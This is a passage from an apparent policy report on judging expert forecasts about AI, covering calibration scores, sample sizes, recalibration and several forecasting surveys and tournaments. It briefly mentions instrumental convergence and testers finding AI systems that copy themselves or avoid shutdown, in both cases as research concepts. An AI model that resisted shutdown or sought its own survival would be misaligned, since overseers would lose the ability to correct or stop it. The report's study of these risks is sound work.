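The calibration score treats seed questions as independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. In one study of political violence, experts estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If attacks rose unexpectedly across the world that year, most of the eight true counts would fall in every expert's top range. A well-calibrated expert would then look badly calibrated because of a single surprise.

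Calleo simulated how the usual score performs when test questions are closely related. A test at the 5% level should wrongly reject about 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, but the score rejected up to 14% with ten such questions and up to 68% with 100. More questions made the problem worse because the method counted each one as new evidence when it mostly repeated the old.

Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of questions with the number of independent questions that would provide the same information. If the ten questions in the table provided only as much information as five independent ones, each T would halve. B's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06, and A's from 0.83 to 0.93. A's score would then be about 16 times B's, instead of about 460 times.

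In three real studies with related questions, Calleo estimated that sets of 21, 18 and 20 questions were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. These estimates are rough. Under other reasonable assumptions about how the questions were related, the 21 questions were equivalent to anywhere from 8 to 15. Calleo also recalculated the weights in 45 published studies, treating the questions in each as equivalent to half as many independent ones. More than 5% of the weight shifted between experts in 44% of the studies, but the expert with the most weight changed in only 9%.

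The correction makes the scores fairer to experts, but in Calleo's simulations it didn't improve the pooled forecasts of new quantities, which were about as accurate as with the usual scores or slightly less so. The usual score penalised everyone too heavily, but this also gave less weight to the experts who really were miscalibrated.

The cut-off made a bigger difference. In simulated panels of eight experts, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off, the error ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher. Colson and Cooke found that the cut-off helped in their real studies, but they compared the two versions on the same questions that had set the weights, and a cut-off chosen because it works best on those questions is bound to do well on them. An official who uses performance weights should probably at least calculate the result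 without a cut-off too.

Related questions also cast some doubt on the cross-validation results. If a surprise affects both the questions that set the weights and those held back, the experts who happened to be right about it will do well on both sets. Calleo suggests keeping related questions in the same set when dividing them. Nobody knows how many of the 42 successes would remain if the questions were divided this way.

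### How many questions a test needs

Williams and colleagues cite Clemen's view that the classical model probably needs more than ten seed questions. They also cite Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most studies have far fewer. The 45 that Calleo reanalysed had 7 to 21 questions each, with a median of ten.

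Ten questions are often enough to detect an expert who is as overconfident as B, but they are much less useful for ranking good experts. Cooke and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts could easily score 0.8 and 0.1, and if their ranges were equally narrow, the luckier one would get eight times the other's weight.

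Small tests have the same problem when the questions are about whether an event will happen and the organisers use Brier scores. Suppose one expert's true long-run Brier score is 0.02 lower than another's. This is roughly the difference between giving 80% and giving 75% to events that happen. On any single question the gap between their scores may be much larger, and in either direction. If it has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.2/√n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of zero, so the expected gap reaches its edge when

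n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 384.

Even then, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. The organisers would need about 785 questions to detect it 80% of the time.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed for the expected gap to reach the edge of the interval | Chance that the better expert leads after ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 384 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 61 | 79% |
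| 0.10 | 15 | 94% |

A panel could therefore use a short test to identify members who are much worse than the rest, but not to decide whether one competent member deserves more weight than another. That decision requires more questions, and more still if the questions are related.

Cooke objects to Brier scores for a different reason. Someone who says that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads scores 0.25 per toss (lower is better), whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. If all 100 landed heads, the Brier score alone would not show that this person was badly wrong. It would still help an official choose between experts, because anyone who had said 90% would have scored 0.01 per toss.

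### Correcting a group's bias

The classical model measures experts' calibration but does not change their answers. Recalibration instead keeps every expert and uses the group's past errors to adjust the forecasts. The Good Judgment Project similarly pushed its combined probabilities towards 0 or 1 to correct for too much caution.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, adjusts its experts' forecasts to correct for pessimism. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for each of six events, along with a "calibrated" version that adjusts for this bias. Publishing both lets readers see what the experts said and decide whether to accept the correction.

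One simple way for the organisers to make such a correction is to compare the odds the experts gave in past forecasts with the odds at which the events happened. Suppose a group gave each of a set of bad events a 30% chance, and only 15% of them happened. The group's odds were 3 to 7 and the real odds were 3 to 17, so its odds were about 2.4 times too high. Dividing the odds in its new forecasts by 2.4 turns 50% into 29% and 10% into 4%.

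This requires less data than weighting, because the organisers estimate one number for the whole group instead of one for each member. It also keeps the knowledge of experts whom the classical model would exclude. B's medians might be excellent even though B's ranges are too narrow, and the organisers could still use those medians after widening the ranges.

However, an official cannot use recalibration to find out which experts know more, or to make an uninformative forecast informative. Experts who learn that the organisers will reduce their forecasts may also start to exaggerate.

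The correction also assumes that the group's bias will stay the same. A group that was too pessimistic about familiar events may be too optimistic about new ones, and then the correction would make its forecasts worse. For rare disasters, it may be impossible to tell whether there is a bias. Suppose a panel gives each of 20 independent disasters a 5% chance. Even if 5% is exactly right, there is a 36% chance that none of them will happen, and the panel might then look too pessimistic.

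## How well AI experts have forecast AI

Since 2021 several groups have collected numerical forecasts about AI and compared them with what happened. The forecasters made errors of level, direction and confidence. An error of level is the distance between an estimate and the outcome. An error of direction is a tendency to miss on the same side, for example by always expecting too little progress. An error of confidence is a range that is too narrow or a probability that is too close to 0 or 1. An official can correct for a steady bias or widen the ranges, but can do little about large errors that follow no pattern.

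### Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives their results on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

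Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, whose scores would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. As in other fields, people who knew nothing about a subject did much worse, but specialists had no clear advantage over skilled generalists.

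The two groups differed on AI, however. Four of the outcomes concerned AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) or a mathematics competition.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
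| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress on these four outcomes, and the superforecasters did so by more. Goldman's method of comparing probabilities is a way to assess how strong a reason this is for governments to trust AI specialists over superforecasters on questions about AI.

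If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the combined result a 0.2% chance by the experts' forecasts and a 0.003% chance by the superforecasters', a ratio of about 65. An official who began with no idea which group understood AI better should then be 98% sure that it was the experts. But all four outcomes depended on how fast general AI models improved. If a single surprise caused all of them, they provide about as much evidence as one question. The ratio then falls to about 3, and the official should be only 74% sure.

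The experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI may come partly from a habit of expecting their own field to advance quickly, and not only from a better understanding of AI. Experts also expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did on the climate questions, and there they were further from the truth. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

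Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of benchmark scores that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and the superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the widest margins. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated. Both studies included the MATH benchmark, so their results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

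By the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. An official who has two rounds of forecasts from each candidate can check whether those who missed badly in the first round changed their approach in the second.

### Medians and trend lines

The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. That is the distance between the 50th and 84th percentiles, and more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. An official with a mixed panel would therefore have gained much more by taking the median of all members' forecasts than by working out which kind of member to trust.

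Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well.

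This comparison suggests that a panel should publish the trend forecast beside its own and explain any difference. It covers all 38 questions, though, so it does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. The panel could also compare its forecasts with AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that some AI systems now perform about as well as superforecasters on the institute's test.

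### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Governments would most like to know whose warnings about catastrophe to believe. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to help, so the tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. They compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with the same participants' estimates of various risks this century. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

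The most accurate participants were roughly as divided over long-run risk as everyone else, so an official had little reason to favour the worried or the calm on the basis of accuracy. Weighting members by their short-run scores would have hardly changed the group's estimate of long-run risk. This does not mean that the worried and the calm are equally likely to be right. Scores based on 38 questions, most of them not about AI, are also noisy enough to hide a weak relationship between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

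Another set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be substantial evidence in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%), which would be almost no evidence in the superforecasters' favour.

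### Forecasts about AI and biological weapons

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would pass certain dangerous thresholds. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

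The experts misjudged the date by at least five years, but their other answers remained useful because the organisers had also asked what would follow if AI passed the test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. A minister who had been told only the first figure would have been relying on an assumption that was already false, while one who had been told both could have switched to the second as soon as o3's result came out. An official who doubts a panel's sense of timing should therefore ask for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how the risk would change if a particular event happened.

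Experts have made forecasts about AI's effect on laboratory work, which is different from answering test questions. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

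| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. The percentages correspond to about five successful novices without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%, but even the superforecasters' median forecast was above that range.

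The virologists made the largest errors, mostly because they expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners. They expected AI to raise the success rate by about ten percentage points, close to the eight points that the superforecasters expected. Parry and colleagues warn that their groups of forecasters were small, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

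The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the specialists both here and on the tournament's AI questions. Low estimates were inaccurate when AI improved quickly on benchmarks and accurate when AI made no measurable difference in a laboratory. A forecaster who tends to expect little change can therefore look skilful or ignorant depending on which questions the organisers choose. Before giving extra weight to someone with a good score, an official should check that the seed questions covered both big changes and cases where little changed.

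The most accurate forecasters again had views about catastrophe similar to the others'. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's result gave a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 a median probability of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

### A monthly panel of AI experts

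Some of the tournament's participants were people a minister would be unlikely to consult. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect monthly forecasts from experts chosen because policymakers would consult them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and gave written reasons for their forecasts.

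In the first three surveys, the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists differed only slightly, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. A government that balances its panel by profession may therefore get varied knowledge but similar forecasts. The agreement also doesn't prove that the forecasts are accurate, since the groups' errors may be correlated.

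Individual experts nevertheless disagreed widely, for example about whether AI would by 2040 solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in the forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty (49%) and disagreement between experts (51%). If variation is measured by variance, the calculation is

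total variance = average variance of each expert's forecast + variance of the experts' central estimates.

The typical expert's standard deviation is then √0.49, or 70%, of the whole panel's. A minister who consults one typical expert, even a candid one, would get a range about 30% narrower than the whole panel's. That range would also be centred on one person's view, and the minister could tell little from the expert's profession about whether that view was high or low for the panel.

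At least one of the panel's forecasts has already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

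That is probably right, but this benchmark is weak evidence for it. A reader commented under the institute's post that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and those four had solved three different problems between them. With 15 problems, each one changes the score by nearly seven percentage points, and a model that solves a third of such problems on average could easily score 20% or 47% on a particular set. Much of the experts' apparent four-year error could therefore be due to luck on two or three problems.

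A question put to the panel also shows how bad wording can mislead officials. The institute first reported that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress.

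The two questions can have very different answers. To adapt an example of titotal's, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The most likely share, however, is 20%. The same belief could therefore lead her to answer 20%, 36% or, if she misread the question, 23%. At least one superforecaster said he had misread it.

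The institute corrected its report, but its researchers defended the question. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast, but anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal agreed that scoring was valuable and suggested asking both questions. The criticism applied to only one of the 18 questions.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Respondents who expected less progress could only choose "slow" as the nearest match, so the scenarios may have made substantial progress seem like the minimum.

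### The forecasts for 2025

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports on their survey, which had a much shorter horizon. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

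| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
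| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The organisers updated some of the benchmark figures during the survey, after OpenAI announced o3.)

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Respondents expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached, and about three times as much public concern as there was. Because the errors went in both directions, a government that raised all of a panel's forecasts because AI experts had underestimated benchmark scores would have improved the revenue forecast but made the forecast of public concern worse.

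About three-quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Their success in forecasting benchmarks is further evidence that accurate forecasting does not require a long career. It does not show that they were better forecasters than the experts in the 2022 tournament, who answered different questions and had to look almost three years ahead instead of one.

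The two worst underestimates came partly from old figures that the organisers gave respondents. The revenue figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, but by the end of that year the three companies' combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the old figure. The same growth from the newer figure would have given $21.8 billion, so the old figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The organisers also gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, because they did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Officials should therefore give advisers the latest data, including unpublished test results where the law allows.

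News during the survey also changed the forecasts a lot. OpenAI announced in December that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Comparing two experts' forecasts is therefore fair only if both answered at about the same time.

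Four further questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

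OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and dropped the fourth category, persuasion. Binksmith and colleagues wrote the following month that they would not be able to settle the question about weapons either. Leaving out the weapons question would improve the score from 0.26 to 0.14. A panel's test questions should not depend on categories that the company being discussed can redefine.

### Forecasters with a theory about what comes next

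The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities then increase very quickly. Three of its staff let the organisers publish their names with their forecasts for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench and public concern. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. In each case, they had expected too much progress.

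All three ranked in the top tenth, which is good evidence that they can forecast AI a year ahead. However, staff could choose whether to share their names, so the published ranks may make the group look better than it was. Their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how to settle the questions, so he kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous, but an official would still want someone outside the group to do this job.

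The ranks do not test the central claim of *AI 2027*, because the surge in capabilities it describes would come later. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their benchmark forecasts were about right, but the AI Futures Project notes that it would be naive to conclude from this that the world is on course for such machines in 2030. Respondents who expected them later forecast the benchmarks slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

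People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AI to take decades to match people. Someone with that view may accept that scores will rise quickly but doubt that the tests measure what most jobs require. To find where the two sides' forecasts differ, a government would need to ask other questions, such as how many workers a particular industry will employ in two years.

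An official could hear that such machines will probably arrive by 2030, or only after several decades, depending on which experts he or she invites. Accurate forecasts of one year's benchmark scores do not show which answer is right.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Between a third and two-fifths of the people who answered each question in the AI Digest survey also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, as did 73% of the ranges for public concern but only 58% of those for revenue.

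These respondents seem to have judged their uncertainty about benchmarks well, and better than most specialists who have taken Cooke's tests in other fields. But their hundreds of ranges cover only seven events, so the ranges are not independent. When revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, many respondents were wrong together, as experts are when the answers to their seed questions share a cause. The respondents who gave ranges may also have been more careful than those who did not.

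In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) found a way to detect overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. He asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each one requested a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. No possible answer fell within more than half of the readers' ranges. He found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

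The method works because only one value can turn out to be true. If 60 panel members each give a 90% range and are well calibrated as a group, about 54 of the ranges should contain the outcome. If no value falls in more than 30 of the ranges, at least 30 members will be wrong, rather than the six or so that their stated confidence implies. An official can do this count on the day the forecasts arrive and ask members to explain or widen their ranges before the panel reports to ministers. The count cannot show which members are overconfident, and it misses cases where everyone gives the same narrow range and is wrong.

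## What is different about expertise in AI

Much of the research on expert judgement comes from older fields such as medicine, politics and volcanology, and AI may differ from them. No single field covers everything an adviser needs to know, estimates can change with the wording of a question, and experts may stay divided after long discussion. AI companies keep much of the relevant knowledge to themselves, it goes out of date quickly, and many of the people who have it also have a financial interest in the industry.

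### Knowledge split between fields

A person can know how to build AI models but know little about the research on how those models might become dangerous. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety research, and how far they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

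Nearly everyone in the sample knew basic machine learning terms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some technical concepts in machine learning.

People who knew more about safety research tended to be more worried about AI. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

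Field suggests that some sceptics doubt the risk because they do not know the research, not because they disagree with it. The correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with the research and people's answers is weak support for this. Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and with 111 respondents the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so the causation might run the other way.

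A person's job could explain both the familiarity and the worry. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme on which Field did the survey. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.7 standard deviations above everyone else's. Multiplying these two gaps by the two groups' shares of the sample gives the correlation that this small group would produce by itself:

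0.093 × 0.907 × (−1.4) × 1.7 = −0.20.

That is nearly the whole correlation, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to test for causation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention catastrophe. None of the texts clearly changed people's views. However, only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor test of how knowing a field affects people's views.

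Even a strong correlation would not show that the worried experts are right. People who know many astrological terms are probably also more likely to believe in astrology. Field's figures on familiarity are more useful to an official than the correlation. Among academics, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. A panel of ten academics like those in the sample would include about seven who did not know one of the main arguments they had to assess.

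### Answers that depend on wording

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work. It asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", which means that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

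In every survey, the predicted date for machines being able to do every occupation has been more than 50 years after the predicted date for every task. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

| Year of survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
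|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest figures, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. The 2022 and 2023 dates are from Korzekwa and co-authors at AI Impacts. The 2016 dates are the survey year plus 45 and 120 years, the figures given in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019).

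Each respondent answered only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions may contribute. Perhaps respondents who read about occupations thought of judges and priests, whom the public might not want to replace.

The gap between the two dates has shrunk since 2022, but it is still about three times the 19 years by which the date for tasks has moved since 2016. An official who tells a minister that researchers expect machines to match people by 2042 should therefore also mention 2098. On a small panel, the official could ask every member both questions and discuss any inconsistent answers.

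The headline dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives several pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The choice of average can also matter a great deal. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of a single system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The median answer was 50 years and the mean was 106.

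People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than people at two more general conferences. An organiser who recruits a whole panel at one kind of event may therefore partly determine the panel's forecast.

Researchers' views on catastrophe also vary with the wording of the question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The share who gave at least 10% in 2023 ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the version of the question. But when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. These results are compatible, since a person can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about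 problems that are already happening.

None of these surveys tested the same wordings on experts in an older field, so they do not show that AI experts are unusually sensitive to wording. But AI experts cannot compare these estimates with past cases, as epidemiologists can with epidemics, because machines have never taken over all work.

### Disagreement after eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether experts who disagree would converge if they had enough time to talk (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, while the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

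For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This fall was partly due to events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

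Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

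The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers discovering dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

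An example of theirs helps to explain why even good evidence may change little. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates average

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

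The person will therefore probably become slightly more worried, and has only a one in five chance of becoming much less worried. A government that waits for events to settle such a dispute may wait a long time.

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the study does not show that AI experts in general are this divided. It also mostly compares generalists with specialists suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from knowledge of AI and how much from how the organisers recruited each group. Bengio and colleagues describe a smaller split in a later pilot study, which asked whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%.

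An official who wanted a single estimate from the two groups in the 2023 study would get about 10% by averaging 20% and 0.12%, but 1.7% by averaging their log-odds. Asking both groups what they would do may be more useful. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. The groups were also much closer on the probability of severe harm of any kind, including very low human well-being, over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

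### Knowledge held inside companies

Survey organisers have trouble reaching the people who know the newest models best. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably heard from too few researchers at frontier companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. One of their most frequent concerns was that AI would speed up progress out of public view.

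Outsiders rely on AI companies to disclose how much work AI does there. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the figure was above 90% by November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. These figures come from the companies and measure the amount of work AI does, not its quality.

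They do show how quickly inside knowledge can go out of date. Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, before almost all of this increase, and AI Impacts published their answers 21 months later. An engineer who left Anthropic at the end of 2024 would remember a company where people still wrote nearly all the code. The EU panel excludes current employees of AI companies, so a former employee's inside knowledge could be two years old by the end of a term. Knowing how to design a fair test or spot a badly supported claim stays useful for longer.

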